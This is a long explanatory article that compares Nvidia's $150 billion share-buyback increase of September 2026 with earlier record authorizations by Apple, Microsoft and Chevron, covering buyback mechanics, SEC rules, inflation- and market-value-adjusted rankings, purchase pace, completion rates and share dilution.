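# Nvidia's $150 billion buyback increase of September 2026 compared with earlier record share repurchase authorizations

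## What Nvidia's board authorized, and how a buyback works

A share repurchase, or buyback, is a company's purchase of its own shares. Holders who sell receive cash, and fewer shares remain outstanding. In the United States, a buyback normally begins with an authorization, a board's permission to spend up to a stated sum on repurchases. On 28 September 2026, Nvidia, the American chip company, announced that its board had added $150 billion to its existing authorization. *Nvidia boosts share buyback by record $150 billion*, a Reuters report published by KSL, called the increase a record, ahead of the $110 billion that Apple's board approved in 2024.

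Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, and sells them with networking equipment as systems for the data centers where companies train and run AI models. Nvidia (2026) reported in its quarterly filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, that demand for those systems raised its revenue to $96.2 billion in the three months to 26 July 2026, more than double the figure of a year earlier. The filing also shows that about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue remained after the cost of making the goods.

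Because of how an authorization works, the board's vote can't establish how much cash those sales bring in, though $150 billion may turn out to be roughly right.

### The terms of the increase

The $150 billion was added to earlier authorizations. The board had approved an additional $80 billion on 18 May, and Nvidia still had $99.3 billion left to spend on 26 July. (Nvidia (2026), its August results release, put this at about $99.0 billion.) In September the company said its remaining authorization, including the increase, was about $235 billion. Subtracting the new $150 billion leaves about $85 billion from the earlier authorizations, so Nvidia had apparently spent around $14 billion on its own shares in the nine weeks since late July. Nvidia reported in November that the balance had fallen to $227.3 billion by 25 October.

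The increase has no expiry date, but Nvidia expects to "execute" the program through fiscal 2028, which ends on 30 January 2028, according to *Nvidia's board increases chipmaker's share buyback plan by $150 billion* (Associated Press, 2026). This could mean that Nvidia intends to have spent the whole $235 billion by that date, or only that it intends to keep buying until then. Reuters reports that Nvidia expects to use the remaining capacity through fiscal 2028, which is closer to the first reading but still ambiguous.

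Nvidia would have to spend about $44 billion a quarter to use the full authorized amount in the sixteen months after the announcement, more than twice the $19.7 billion it spent on repurchases in the quarter to July. It isn't obliged to spend it all, and any unspent amount carries over into the following year without another board vote.

Nvidia also described the increase as the largest ever. The claim is based on the dollar amount authorized, without adjusting for inflation or company size. KSL reported a calculation by the data company LSEG that $150 billion exceeds the market value (share price multiplied by the number of shares outstanding) of about 84% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and its chief executive at the time, said the authorization "reflects our confidence in the long-term opportunity ahead." He did not promise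 in that statement that Nvidia would buy any particular number of shares.

### From the vote to fewer shares

A board vote allows the company's finance staff to start buying shares, but doesn't itself spend any money. Nvidia lists several ways to make the purchases. The simplest is on the open market, where a broker buys shares on an exchange at the going price and the sellers usually don't know that the company is the buyer. Nvidia may also negotiate privately with a large holder, or leave instructions in advance under a trading plan. Or it may sign a structured repurchase agreement, in which a bank typically takes the cash up front and delivers shares over the following weeks or months.

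Once a purchase settles, the company either cancels the shares or holds them in its treasury. Either way, the shares receive no dividends, carry no votes and are excluded from the share count used to calculate earnings per share. That count rarely falls by the full number bought, because companies like Nvidia keep issuing new shares to employees as part of their pay.

A company buying its own shares could bid up the price, or buy at a low price before disclosing good news. SEC Rule 10b-18, which dates from 1982, addresses the first of these abuses. It gives a company that meets the rule's conditions on a given day a safe harbor from manipulation charges based only on the manner, timing, price or volume of its purchases.

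To qualify for the automatic protection, the company must buy through a single broker or dealer on any given day. It may not make the opening trade or, if its shares are heavily traded, buy in the last ten minutes before the close. It may not pay more than the highest independent bid or the last independent sale price, whichever is higher. Its daily purchases may not exceed 25% of the share's average daily trading volume over the previous four weeks, with a limited exception for large blocks. A company that buys outside these limits loses the protection but does not necessarily break the law. Because of the volume limit, a very large open-market buyback takes time, however much cash the company has.

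Companies rely on prearranged trading plans under SEC Rule 10b5-1 to defend against accusations of insider trading, because Rule 10b-18 offers no such protection. The company must adopt a written plan in good faith, at a time when it holds no important information that the public lacks. The plan sets the amounts, prices and dates of purchases, or a formula for them, and the broker follows it. If the broker buys in the last weeks of a quarter, when executives already know that the results will be strong, the company can answer an accusation of insider trading by showing that it gave the instructions before anyone knew the results. Buying can therefore continue through weeks when a cautious company would otherwise stay out of the market.

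The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 put a 1% federal excise tax on certain repurchases made after 31 December 2022. According to Nvidia, the tax applies to repurchases in excess of the shares a company issues for employee compensation. The tax on $150 billion of purchases would be at most $1.5 billion. Nvidia includes the tax in the cost of the shares it buys, and judged that the tax was not significant in the first half of fiscal 2027. A 1% tax probably has little influence on whether a company buys back shares.

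Other uses for the money matter much more. Nvidia's purchases depend on market conditions, operating requirements and other investment opportunities, and it can suspend the program at any time. *Nvidia adds $150 billion to its historic stock buyback* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought back $45 billion of its shares in 2025 but had bought none in 2026 by late September. Hoffman writes that other big technology companies have had to choose between paying for the AI buildout and rewarding their shareholders, and that Huang was betting Nvidia could do both.

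A company's capital return consists of share repurchases and dividends, which are cash payments on every share. Dividends are harder to cut than buybacks. In May, Nvidia raised its quarterly dividend from 1 cent to 25 cents a share, which costs about $6 billion a quarter. The board can cut that too, but every shareholder would see the smaller payment at once, whereas outsiders may learn of a slower buyback only from the next quarterly accounts.

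### Earnings per share and the price paid

Companies often justify buybacks by their effect on earnings per share, which is profit divided by the number of shares. For example, a hypothetical company with 100 shares and an annual profit of $800 earns $8 a share. If its business is worth $8,000 and it holds $2,000 of spare cash, the whole company is worth $10,000, or $100 a share.

Now the company spends the $2,000 on 20 of its own shares at $100 each and retires them. Profit is still $800, ignoring the interest the cash used to earn, but it is divided among only 80 shares. Earnings per share therefore rise by a quarter, to $10.

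The remaining holders are no richer either. The $2,000 has left the company, and a business worth $8,000 divided among 80 shares is worth $100 a share, exactly as before. They gain only if the company bought for less than the shares were worth, and they lose if it overpaid:

| Price paid per share | Shares bought | Shares left | Earnings per share | Value of each remaining share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
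| No buyback | 0 | 100 | $8.00 | $100.00 |
| $80 | 25 | 75 | $10.67 | $106.67 |
| $100 | 20 | 80 | $10.00 | $100.00 |
| $125 | 16 | 84 | $9.52 | $95.24 |

Earnings per share rise at all three prices, even at $125, where the holders who stayed lose almost 5% to those who sold. Nobody knows a real company's true value precisely. Nvidia's depends mostly on how long customers keep buying AI systems at about the present rate, so investors who disagree about that can also disagree about whether the same purchase is a bargain or a waste.

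Reducing the number of shares also raises Nvidia's earnings per share much less than profit growth does. Its profit and earnings per share for the July quarter imply about 24.3 billion shares, including those it may yet issue to staff. It bought 94 million that quarter, less than 0.4% of the total, at an average of about $210. At that price, $150 billion would buy roughly 715 million shares, or 3%, and raise earnings per share by about 3%, before counting any new shares for staff. Over the year to that quarter, net income rose 126% and earnings per share rose 128%, so almost all of the increase in earnings per share came from higher profit.

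### Why free cash flow is a better measure than profit

A company pays for its shares in cash, and its profit can differ widely from the cash it takes in. In the first half of fiscal 2027, the six months to 26 July 2026, Nvidia earned net income of $118.0 billion, while its operations brought in $74.4 billion of cash.

Part of the gap comes from the $23.7 billion of gains Nvidia recorded on its holdings in other companies. Most of these gains were unrealized, meaning the holdings had risen in value but Nvidia had not sold them, so the gains added to profit without bringing in cash. Nvidia had also given certain customers with strong credit ratings longer to pay under large agreements that run over several quarters, so it booked sales before receiving the cash. Some items, such as paying staff in shares, work in the other direction. Share-based pay reduced profit by $4.0 billion in the half-year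 but used no cash, although a company that buys back shares to offset the new ones does end up spending cash.

Free cash flow is cash from operations minus spending on property, equipment and similar assets. Cash from operations is what customers have paid, less what the company has paid to suppliers, staff and tax authorities, so it excludes paper gains and unpaid invoices. Profit spreads the cost of a building or machine over the years of its use, whereas free cash flow subtracts the full amount when the company pays. Free cash flow is therefore a fair estimate of what a company could give shareholders in a period without borrowing or running down its savings. Companies define the measure slightly differently, so comparisons between them need some care.

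A company may need its free cash flow for other things, because the usual definition doesn't deduct stakes it buys in other firms or bills that fall due in later years. It can also draw on savings or borrow to buy back shares, so a completed buyback doesn't show where the cash came from. Nvidia itself sold $25 billion of notes in June 2026 for general corporate purposes.

An authorization is even weaker evidence of the cash that AI chip sales generate, because it is a statement of intent that the directors can leave unused. We need other evidence before we can draw conclusions about that cash from the $150 billion figure.

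## Board announcements: how $150 billion ranks against earlier records

Nvidia's $150 billion increase is the largest sum a board has added in a single vote, exceeding Apple's $110 billion of May 2024 by $40 billion, or 36%. Birinyi Associates, a research firm that tracks buybacks, ranked Apple's authorization at the time as the largest in history, ahead of Apple's own earlier ones, according to The Nightly's *Apple announces largest-ever $US110 billion share buyback as iPhone sales drop 10pc*. Other measures give different rankings, and Nvidia comes last in some of them.

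### The largest authorizations

Apple's board votes on buybacks every spring, when the company reports its results for the March quarter. Apple (2018) announced a new authorization of $100 billion. The next was $75 billion, according to MacRumors' *Apple Reports 2Q 2019 Results* (2019), and Apple (2020) added only $50 billion in the first months of the pandemic. Apple (2021), Apple (2022) and Apple (2023) each added $90 billion. Apple (2024) added $110 billion, and Apple (2025) and Apple (2026) each added $100 billion.

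Nvidia's large authorizations are more recent. Its board added $25 billion in August 2023 (Denzer, 2023, *NVIDIA (NVDA) adds $25 billion to share buyback program*) and $50 billion a year later (Denzer, 2024, *NVIDIA (NVDA) adds $50 billion to its share buyback program*). Another $60 billion followed in August 2025, reported as a record (The Motley Fool, 2025, *Nvidia just announced a record $60 billion buyback*). It can only have been a record for Nvidia, since Apple had authorized more than $60 billion in seven of the previous eight springs. Nvidia then announced $80 billion in May 2026 (Nvidia, 2026).

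Outside these two companies, the largest authorization in the table below is Chevron's $75 billion in January 2023, which followed a year of very high oil and gas prices.

| Sum added | Company | Announced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $150 billion | Nvidia | 28 September 2026 |
| $110 billion | Apple | 2 May 2024 |
| $100 billion | Apple | 1 May 2018, 1 May 2025, 30 April 2026 |
| $90 billion | Apple | 28 April 2021, 28 April 2022, 4 May 2023 |
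| $80 billion | Nvidia | 20 May 2026 |
| $75 billion | Apple | 30 April 2019 |
| $75 billion | Chevron | 25 January 2023 |
| $70 billion | Alphabet | April of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025 |
| $60 billion | Microsoft | September 2021, September 2024 |
| $60 billion | Nvidia | August 2025 |
| $50 billion | Meta | October 2021, February 2024 |
| $50 billion | Apple | 30 April 2020 |
| $50 billion | Nvidia | August 2024 |
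| $30 billion | Microsoft | 20 July 2004 |
| $25 billion | Nvidia | 23 August 2023 |

Nvidia's $150 billion increase is larger than any single Apple authorization, but Apple's board authorized more in total from 2023 to 2026. It approved $400 billion in four votes (90 + 110 + 100 + 100), while Nvidia's board approved $365 billion in five (25 + 50 + 60 + 80 + 150). Apple's annual authorization has changed little since 2021, whereas Nvidia's latest increase is six times the one it made three years earlier.

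### What lay behind the earlier records

Apple could authorize $100 billion in buybacks in 2018 largely because of profits it had made years before. Until the end of 2017, an American company owed US tax of up to 35% on most of its foreign profits, less a credit for foreign taxes, but only when it brought the money home, so Apple kept most of its cash abroad. In December 2017 Congress passed a law that taxed those accumulated profits once, at 15.5% for the part held in cash, whether or not the company brought them home. This left Apple little reason to keep the money overseas.

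Luca Maestri, then Apple's chief financial officer, said "access to our global cash" had given the company flexibility. On the earnings call, Tim Cook, the chief executive, also credited tax reform, according to the live notes in MacRumors' *Apple Reports Q2 2018 Results* (2018).

Apple was buying back shares before the law passed. It began its capital return program in 2012 and expanded it to $300 billion several months before Congress acted (Apple, 2017). By March 2018, it had spent $200 billion on repurchases under the program, borrowing in the United States to help pay for them while it kept its own cash abroad. The law let Apple use far more of that cash at once. The 2018 record is therefore decent evidence about iPhone sales over the previous decade, but rather weak evidence about sales in 2018.

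Apple's 2024 record had no such one-off cause. It also came in a quarter when Apple's revenue fell 4% from a year earlier and, as The Nightly reported, iPhone sales fell 10%. A mature company can set a record while its sales shrink if it still earns much more than it needs to reinvest. Nvidia's increase followed a quarter in which revenue more than doubled, but no one could infer that growth from the $150 billion alone.

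The reasons executives give are also poor evidence about demand. Maestri cited "our confidence in Apple's future" in 2018, in 2023 and again in the weak spring of 2024. Huang also spoke of confidence in September 2026. They may have meant it, but executives can express confidence whether sales are rising or falling.

Microsoft's July 2004 plan was an earlier landmark among technology companies. Microsoft (2004) announced that it would buy back up to $30 billion of its shares over four years, pay a special dividend of $3 a share ($32 billion in total), and double its regular dividend to about $3.5 billion a year. It valued the whole plan at up to $75 billion.

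Microsoft had $56 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of March 2004. Brad Smith, its general counsel, said the company had always believed it needed to resolve most of its legal issues before deciding what to do with its cash. By July, a federal appeals court had upheld its antitrust settlement with the US Department of Justice, and Microsoft had settled large private cases with AOL and Sun Microsystems. A European antitrust case remained, but the executives thought they now understood how much it might cost.

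According to Microsoft's transcript of that day's conference call, John Connors, the chief financial officer, said there was "no perfect right answer" on how to split the money. Some investors wanted cash to invest as they pleased, some wanted only buybacks, and others wanted a higher regular dividend, so Microsoft gave each group something. Connors said tax on overseas cash had played no part in the decision, unlike in Apple's case fourteen years later. Steve Ballmer, the chief executive, ruled out borrowing to buy shares.

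Little of the $30 billion appears to have been new spending. On the call, one caller noted that Microsoft had been buying back $6 billion to $6.5 billion of shares a year to offset employee stock options, and asked whether the new plan would come on top of that. Ballmer replied that the plan included those purchases. Four more years at the old rate would have cost $24 billion to $26 billion, leaving only about $4 billion to $6 billion for extra purchases.

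### Measuring the record in other ways

Nvidia's lead over Apple is larger when measured by remaining authorization, with about $235 billion available after the September vote compared with roughly $110 billion for Apple in 2018. Apple had used about $200 billion of a $210 billion authorization by March 2018, before adding the new $100 billion.

Apple's available buyback authorization in May 2024 would have matched Nvidia's in September 2026 only if Apple had $125 billion left from earlier authorizations, in addition to the new $110 billion. That is very unlikely, because its board had authorized $90 billion a year before, and Apple was returning more than $23 billion a quarter to shareholders at the time, mostly through repurchases.

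Apple's $300 billion figure from 2017 isn't comparable to Nvidia's $235 billion. It included dividends as well as repurchases, and it counted everything Apple had paid out since 2012. Nvidia's figure covers only future repurchases.

Adjusting for inflation narrows Nvidia's lead and moves Apple's $100 billion authorization of 2018 into second place, ahead of its $110 billion authorization of 2024. The US consumer price index was 251.6 in May 2018, 314.1 in May 2024 and 324.8 in September 2025. Assuming prices rose another 3.5% in the following year, the index was about 336 when Nvidia announced its increase. In September 2026 dollars, Apple's 2018 authorization then comes to $134 billion (100 × 336 ÷ 251.6) and its 2024 authorization to $118 billion (110 × 336 ÷ 314.1).

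In real terms, Apple's largest authorization was in 2018, and Nvidia's was about 12% larger. The inflation assumed for the final year makes little difference to the ranking, because prices would have had to rise by about 16% in those twelve months for Apple's 2018 authorization to match Nvidia's.

The order reverses when we divide each sum by the company's market value on the day.

The $150 billion increase equals about 2.7% of Nvidia's market value, which was about $5.6 trillion on the morning of the announcement. This estimate multiplies a share price of about $231 by the roughly 24.3 billion shares outstanding on average in the April quarter. The share price is based on the 2025 close of $186.50 and an Associated Press report that the shares were up about 24% for the year that morning. As a rough check, MarketBeat's *NVIDIA (NASDAQ:NVDA) to Repurchase $80.00 billion in Outstanding Stock*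 put the May increase at up to 1.5% of the company's stock, which implies a value of about $5.3 trillion at that time.

Apple's $110 billion buyback authorization was 4.1% of its $2.7 trillion market value on 2 May 2024. That value is based on the day's closing price of $173 and about 15.4 billion shares, a count calculated from the quarterly profit of $23.6 billion, or $1.53 a share, in MacRumors' *Apple Reports 2Q 2024 Results* (2024).

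The same division for 2018, $13.8 billion by $2.73, gives 5.05 billion shares. (Apple split each share into four in 2020, so the earlier count is much lower.) At the closing price of $169 on 1 May 2018, the company was worth about $855 billion, and $100 billion was 11.7% of it. RTTNews' *Apple Q2 Results Beat Street View On Strong iPhone, iPad Sales* (2021) gives a closing price of $133.58 on the day of that year's $90 billion increase. With about 16.9 billion shares, that increase was worth 4.0% of the company, so even in an ordinary year Apple's increase was a larger share of its value than Nvidia's.

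Microsoft's special dividend of $3 a share cost $32 billion, which implies 10.7 billion shares. Microsoft (2005) reported that the shares traded between $26.88 and $29.00 in the quarter that included the announcement. The company was therefore worth between $287 billion and $309 billion, and the $30 billion buyback was about 10% of that. Together, the buyback and special dividend would return more than a fifth of Microsoft's market value to shareholders.

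| Authorization | Sum | In September 2026 dollars | Market value | Sum as share of market value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia, September 2026 | $150 billion | $150 billion | $5.6 trillion | 2.7% |
| Apple, May 2024 | $110 billion | $118 billion | $2.7 trillion | 4.1% |
| Apple, May 2018 | $100 billion | $134 billion | $0.86 trillion | 11.7% |
| Microsoft, July 2004 | $30 billion | $53 billion | about $0.3 trillion | about 10% |

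Nvidia's board would have had to authorize roughly $650 billion to match Apple's percentage of 2018.

The percentage of market value is the better measure of how far a buyback could shrink the share count. The dollar amount seems more useful for judging how much cash AI chips generate, because market value also depends on what investors expect a company to earn in later years, and a low percentage can mean either that the buyback is small or that the shares are expensive.

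Nvidia's board authorized less relative to current profit than Apple's did in 2018 or 2024. The $150 billion is about 2.5 times the $59.7 billion that Nvidia earned in the July quarter. Apple's authorizations were 7.2 times its March-quarter profit in 2018 and 4.7 times in 2024. These multiples are rough because Nvidia's profit includes paper gains on its investments, and Apple earns less in the March quarter than in the holiday season.

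According to LSEG, the $150 billion increase exceeds the market value of about 420 of the S&P 500 companies. This compares money that Nvidia may spend over sixteen months with the entire value of other businesses, most of them much smaller than Nvidia. It doesn't show whether the buyback is large for Nvidia, whose own market value is about 37 times the increase.

### How often boards vote, and for how long

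The size of an authorization also depends on how long the board expects it to last. Apple's board tops up its authorization every spring, so it works much like an annual budget. Chevron set no end date for its $75 billion and later gave a range of $10 billion to $20 billion for annual purchases, so the money would last almost four years even at the highest rate. Microsoft spread its $30 billion of 2004 over four years.

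Nvidia's board voted on buybacks each August until 2025. In 2026 it added $80 billion to the authorization in May and $150 billion in September, for a total of $230 billion.

Nvidia's board approved its earlier increases when the existing authorization was running low. In August 2024, Denzer reported, Nvidia had $7.5 billion left after returning $15.4 billion to shareholders in the previous half-year, so the balance would have lasted about one more quarter. A year later, according to The Motley Fool, it had nearly $15 billion left after returning $24.3 billion in six months, again enough for little more than a quarter. Nvidia (2025) reported that $62.2 billion remained at the end of October 2025. By late April 2026 the balance had fallen to $38.5 billion, enough for about two quarters of buying at the rate of the time.

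Nvidia had no such urgent need for a new authorization in September 2026. It had about $85 billion left from earlier ones, enough for more than four quarters at the $19.7 billion it had spent in the July quarter. Continuing at that pace until the end of January 2028 would take about $105 billion, so an increase of $20 billion would have been enough. The other $130 billion lets Nvidia buy much faster or carry a large balance into the following year. The increase is therefore more than a routine renewal, but most of it covers purchases Nvidia would make only if it sped up.

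Spread evenly over sixteen months, Nvidia's $150 billion increase is about $112 billion a year, almost the same as Apple's $110 billion authorization of 2024. But Nvidia expects to use its older balance over the same months, which brings the total to $235 billion, or $176 billion a year. The higher rate is probably the fairer one to compare with Apple's, if Nvidia does intend to spend everything by January 2028.

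### Whether the money is spent, and where it comes from

Alphabet shows how little an authorization commits a company to. Its board approved $70 billion in buybacks every April from 2022 to 2025, but the pause in buying that Hoffman reported began within a year of the last approval. KSL reported that stock buybacks had fallen by about 50% from July to 23 September 2026, so many other companies were apparently cutting their programs while Nvidia expanded its own.

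Announcements are just as unreliable for judging where the money will come from. Microsoft already had $56 billion saved in 2004, enough to cover the whole special dividend and most of the buyback. Apple had about $267 billion in cash and securities in 2018, more than twice what its board had authorized.

Nvidia had much less on hand relative to its buyback authorization. On 26 April 2026 it held $13.2 billion in cash, $37.1 billion in debt securities and $30.2 billion in marketable shares of other companies. The total, about $81 billion, was roughly a third of the $235 billion it was authorized to spend five months later. To use the full authorization, Nvidia would therefore have to rely mostly on cash it earned or borrowed after April.

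## Purchase records: how much of an authorization is spent

Nvidia bought about $22 billion of its own shares in the quarter to 25 October 2026, more than in any earlier quarter. It has the largest authorization, but its quarterly purchases have not yet matched the $26.5 billion Apple bought in the spring quarter of 2024. Nvidia would have to buy about twice as fast as it did in the October quarter to use the whole authorization by January 2028.

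### Working out what Nvidia bought

Every purchase reduces the remaining authorization, so the amount spent in a quarter is the opening balance, plus anything the board added, minus the closing balance. Nvidia had $99.3 billion (or about $99.0 billion) available on 26 July, the board added $150 billion, and $227.3 billion was left on 25 October. Nvidia therefore spent $22.0 billion (or $21.7 billion) on repurchases between those dates.

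Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the same quarter. Subtracting the roughly $6.0 billion dividend it paid on 1 October leaves $22.1 billion for repurchases.

The same method works for the previous two quarters. The opening balance for the April quarter was about $58.5 billion, which is the $57.0 billion Nvidia had left on 22 February plus the $1.5 billion it had spent in the four weeks before that.

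| Quarter to | Purchases, from the authorization balance | Dividends | Sum | Capital return Nvidia announced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26 April 2026 | $20.0 billion | $0.2 billion | $20.2 billion | about $20.0 billion |
| 26 July 2026 | $19.2–19.5 billion | $6.0 billion | $25.2–25.5 billion | about $26.0 billion |
| 25 October 2026 | $21.7–22.0 billion | $6.0 billion | $27.7–28.0 billion | $28.1 billion |

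Part of the remaining gaps comes from the 1% excise tax, which Nvidia includes in the reported cost of the repurchases ($20.2 billion in the April quarter and $19.7 billion in the July quarter) but doesn't deduct from the authorization. Rounding probably explains the rest, since Nvidia called the April and July totals approximate.

The cash-flow statement gives another slightly different figure. Nvidia paid out $19.3 billion for repurchases in the April quarter, almost $1 billion less than their reported cost, because it pays for shares only when a trade settles and pays the excise tax later. Over the half-year the gap was $0.8 billion, on purchases of $39.8 billion. None of these differences is large enough to affect a comparison with Apple.

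### The pace the plan needs

As of 25 October, Nvidia would have to spend about $45 billion a quarter to use up its remaining authorization by the end of fiscal 2028, up from about $44 billion. A weekly rate is more exact because one of the five remaining quarters has an extra week. Nvidia would need to spend $3.4 billion a week for 66 weeks, compared with about $1.7 billion a week in the October quarter.

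If Nvidia kept to the October pace, it would spend about $112 billion by the end of January 2028. The first $77 billion would use up the authorization left from before September, so only about $35 billion would come out of the new $150 billion.

Nvidia could also increase its purchases gradually. They rose by about 12% between the July and October quarters, and at that growth rate they would total about $157 billion over the next five quarters. To spend the full amount, Nvidia would have to increase its purchases by about 25% every quarter, reaching about $67 billion in the fifth.

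Nvidia has bought at the required pace before, though only briefly. Its filings break purchases down by month:

| Period in 2026 | Weeks | Shares bought | Average price | Spent per week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26 January – 22 February | 4 | 8.2 million | $186.35 | $0.4 billion |
| 23 February – 22 March | 4 | 9.0 million | $183.38 | $0.4 billion |
| 23 March – 26 April | 5 | 91.1 million | $184.98 | $3.4 billion |
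| 27 April – 24 May | 4 | 28.7 million | $214.32 | $1.5 billion |
| 25 May – 21 June | 4 | 7.2 million | $211.29 | $0.4 billion |
| 22 June – 26 July | 5 | 58.5 million | $202.40 | $2.4 billion |

In the five weeks to 26 April, Nvidia spent almost $17 billion on buybacks, or $3.4 billion a week. Its brokers can apparently buy that much, so the trading rules are unlikely to be the obstacle. The plan would require Nvidia to keep up its fastest pace of the half-year for fifteen months.

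The table also shows that a few weeks of buying are a poor guide to the next few. Nvidia made 84% of its April-quarter purchases and 62% of its July-quarter purchases in the last five weeks of the quarter. The timing is only weak evidence that borrowed money paid for the shares. The heavier buying in the July quarter began just after Nvidia issued its notes in June, but Nvidia had followed the same pattern in the April quarter, when it issued no notes.

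The September vote doesn't seem to have changed the pace of buybacks much at first. Nvidia had about $235 billion available when it announced the increase and $227.3 billion four weeks later, so it spent roughly $1.9 billion a week. That is a little more than the $1.6 billion a week it had averaged since late July, but less than it spent in the closing weeks of either earlier quarter. Four weeks is a short time, and the $235 billion is rounded, so we can infer little from this about 2027.

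### Nvidia's purchases beside Apple's

Apple spent $651 billion on repurchases in fiscal years 2018 through 2025, according to its annual reports. Nvidia spent about $96 billion in the corresponding years, most of it in the last two. Apple's fiscal year ends in late September and Nvidia's in late January, so each row of the table below pairs an Apple year with the Nvidia year that ended four months later.

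| Apple's fiscal year | Apple's repurchases | Nvidia's repurchases, year to the following January |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | $72.7 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 2019 | $66.9 billion | none |
| 2020 | $72.4 billion | none |
| 2021 | $86.0 billion | none |
| 2022 | $89.4 billion | $10.0 billion |
| 2023 | $77.6 billion | $9.7 billion |
| 2024 | $94.9 billion | $34.0 billion |
| 2025 | $90.7 billion | $40.4 billion |

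Apple's largest year of repurchases in the table is fiscal 2024, at $94.9 billion, and its largest quarter is April to June 2024, at $26.5 billion. Nvidia bought about 17% less in its October 2026 quarter than Apple did in that largest quarter. In the four quarters to October 2026, Nvidia bought about $66 billion of shares, roughly 70% of Apple's fiscal 2024 total.

So Nvidia's record is, for now, a record in permission only.

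Nvidia could soon pass Apple's fiscal 2024 total. It would need to average just under $24 billion a quarter for a year, only about 8% more than it spent in the October quarter, and it could do that and still have half of its authorization left in January 2028. If it spent the whole authorization at an even rate, it would buy about $179 billion of shares in fiscal 2028 alone, nearly twice that Apple total.

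Apple's purchases have also been much steadier than Nvidia's. Between fiscal 2018 and fiscal 2025, Apple's annual total never fell by more than 13% in a year. Nvidia's purchases can change sharply within a few months. Nvidia returned $37.0 billion to shareholders in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, nearly all of it through repurchases. It bought back only about $4 billion of stock in the next quarter, then $20.2 billion in the quarter after that.

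### How often companies finish what they announce

American companies didn't have to publish monthly purchase tables until 2004, so researchers studying earlier buybacks had to estimate how much a company had bought. Clifford Stephens and Michael Weisbach estimated purchases for 450 programs announced between 1981 and 1990 in *Actual Share Reacquisitions in Open-Market Repurchase Programs* (1998). They used several measures, including falls in the share count and the cash each company reported spending.

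On average, the companies bought 74% to 82% of the announced shares within three years, depending on the measure. More than half bought at least the full amount, while about a tenth bought less than 5% of it.

Stephens and Weisbach also found that companies bought back more shares after their share price had fallen and when their cash flow was high. Completed purchases, unlike authorizations, are therefore some evidence that a company had the cash.

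In *Repurchases, Reputation, and Returns* (2012), Alice Bonaimé compared successive programs by the same companies and found that those that had completed earlier programs tended to complete more of the next one. In *Mandatory Disclosure and Firm Behavior* (2015), Bonaimé found that completion rates rose after the 2004 disclosure rule took effect. Perhaps companies are less willing to announce a buyback they don't intend to carry out when anyone can check the purchases a few months later.

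By this standard Nvidia has a good reputation. OpenCapital's *Share Repurchase Authorization Limit*, a data page compiled from company filings, lists the balance Nvidia had left at the end of most quarters since 2021. Together with the later filings, it shows how long each authorization lasted, assuming Nvidia uses the oldest one first.

At the end of July 2025, Nvidia had $14.7 billion left of the $50 billion authorized in August 2024. It spent about $12.5 billion in the next quarter and $3.7 billion in the one after that, so it used up the authorization between late October 2025 and late January 2026, at most seventeen months after the vote. The $25 billion authorization of August 2023 and the $60 billion authorization of August 2025 each lasted no more than about fourteen months. Nvidia has therefore spent all $135 billion of the three authorizations, each in less than half the three years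 that Stephens and Weisbach allowed.

This is decent evidence that Nvidia will eventually use most of its current authorization, but weaker evidence that it will do so by January 2028. From the end of July 2023 to 25 October 2026, Nvidia spent about $142 billion on its shares. Under the new plan, it would spend $227 billion in about fifteen months, or 1.6 times as much in well under half the time.

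Nvidia has also stopped buying back shares before while it still had authorization to continue. OpenCapital gives the same unused balance, $7.24 billion, for the end of April, July and October 2021, so Nvidia bought nothing under its program for at least six months.

The 74% to 82% average doesn't apply directly to Nvidia's $235 billion. Most companies in the older samples were far smaller and typically announced a number of shares or a percentage of the company. Some may have announced a program mainly to support a weak share price. Nvidia's board instead keeps raising a dollar limit that never expires. A company that does this will eventually finish nearly every authorization unless its business deteriorates, so for Nvidia the speed of buying is more informative than the completion rate.

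The few very large programs are probably a better comparison, though there are too few to support a statistical conclusion. Apple had about $10 billion left to spend in March 2018, and its board authorized another $705 billion from May 2018 to May 2025. By September 2025, less than five months after the last $100 billion vote, Apple had spent about $618 billion of the combined $715 billion, or 86%. Microsoft announced in July 2006 that it had completed its $30 billion program of 2004, two years early. Alphabet's pause in 2026 is the counterexample, and it is the most worrying case for Nvidia's plan because Alphabet stopped buying while it was spending heavily on AI infrastructure.

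### Shares bought and shares issued

A company can spend tens of billions of dollars on buybacks without reducing its share count by much. In the first half of fiscal 2027, Nvidia bought 203 million shares, but the number outstanding fell by only 157 million, from 24,304 million to 24,147 million.

New shares for employees account for the difference. Nvidia issued 69 million shares in those six months and withheld 23 million of them to cover the taxes employees owed on the stock. The remaining 46 million offset almost a quarter of the buyback. At the average price Nvidia paid, about $9 billion of the $39.8 billion it spent on repurchases went toward keeping the share count level.

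Nvidia also paid $4.5 billion in cash to the tax authorities in place of the withheld shares. Withholding shares keeps the share count down, as a repurchase does, but Nvidia reports it separately and doesn't count it against the authorization.

| Company and period | Shares bought | Fall in shares outstanding | Fall as share of opening count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia, year to January 2026 | 282 million | 173 million | 0.7% |
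| Nvidia, six months to July 2026 | 203 million | 157 million | 0.6% |
| Apple, year to September 2023 | 471 million | 393 million | 2.5% |
| Apple, year to September 2024 | 499 million | 433 million | 2.8% |

The contrast is greater over three years. Apple's share count fell from 15.94 billion in September 2022 to 14.77 billion in September 2025, or 7.3%. Nvidia's fell from 24.66 billion in January 2023 to 24.30 billion in January 2026, or 1.4%, after adjusting for its ten-for-one share split in 2024. Apple spent about three times as much as Nvidia over those years, and its percentage reduction was about five times as large. Nvidia bought roughly 800 million shares but issued more than half that number.

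That offset has been shrinking, largely because Nvidia's share price has risen. The stock awards that vested in the first half of fiscal 2027 were worth an average of $54.60 a share when Nvidia granted them. New awards in the same period were worth an average of $183.74 a share, so Nvidia now needs less than a third as many shares to promise the same pay. On 26 July, outstanding awards covered 168 million shares, about 0.7% of its share count.

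At September's share price of about $231, the remaining $227.3 billion would buy about 984 million shares, or 4.1% of the company. If Nvidia kept issuing new shares at the rate of early fiscal 2027, its share count would fall by about 3.6% by the end of January 2028. This is a little under 3% a year, about the same as Apple's reduction in fiscal 2024, when it spent $95 billion on buybacks.

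## Cash-flow accounts: Nvidia beside Apple and earlier technology leaders

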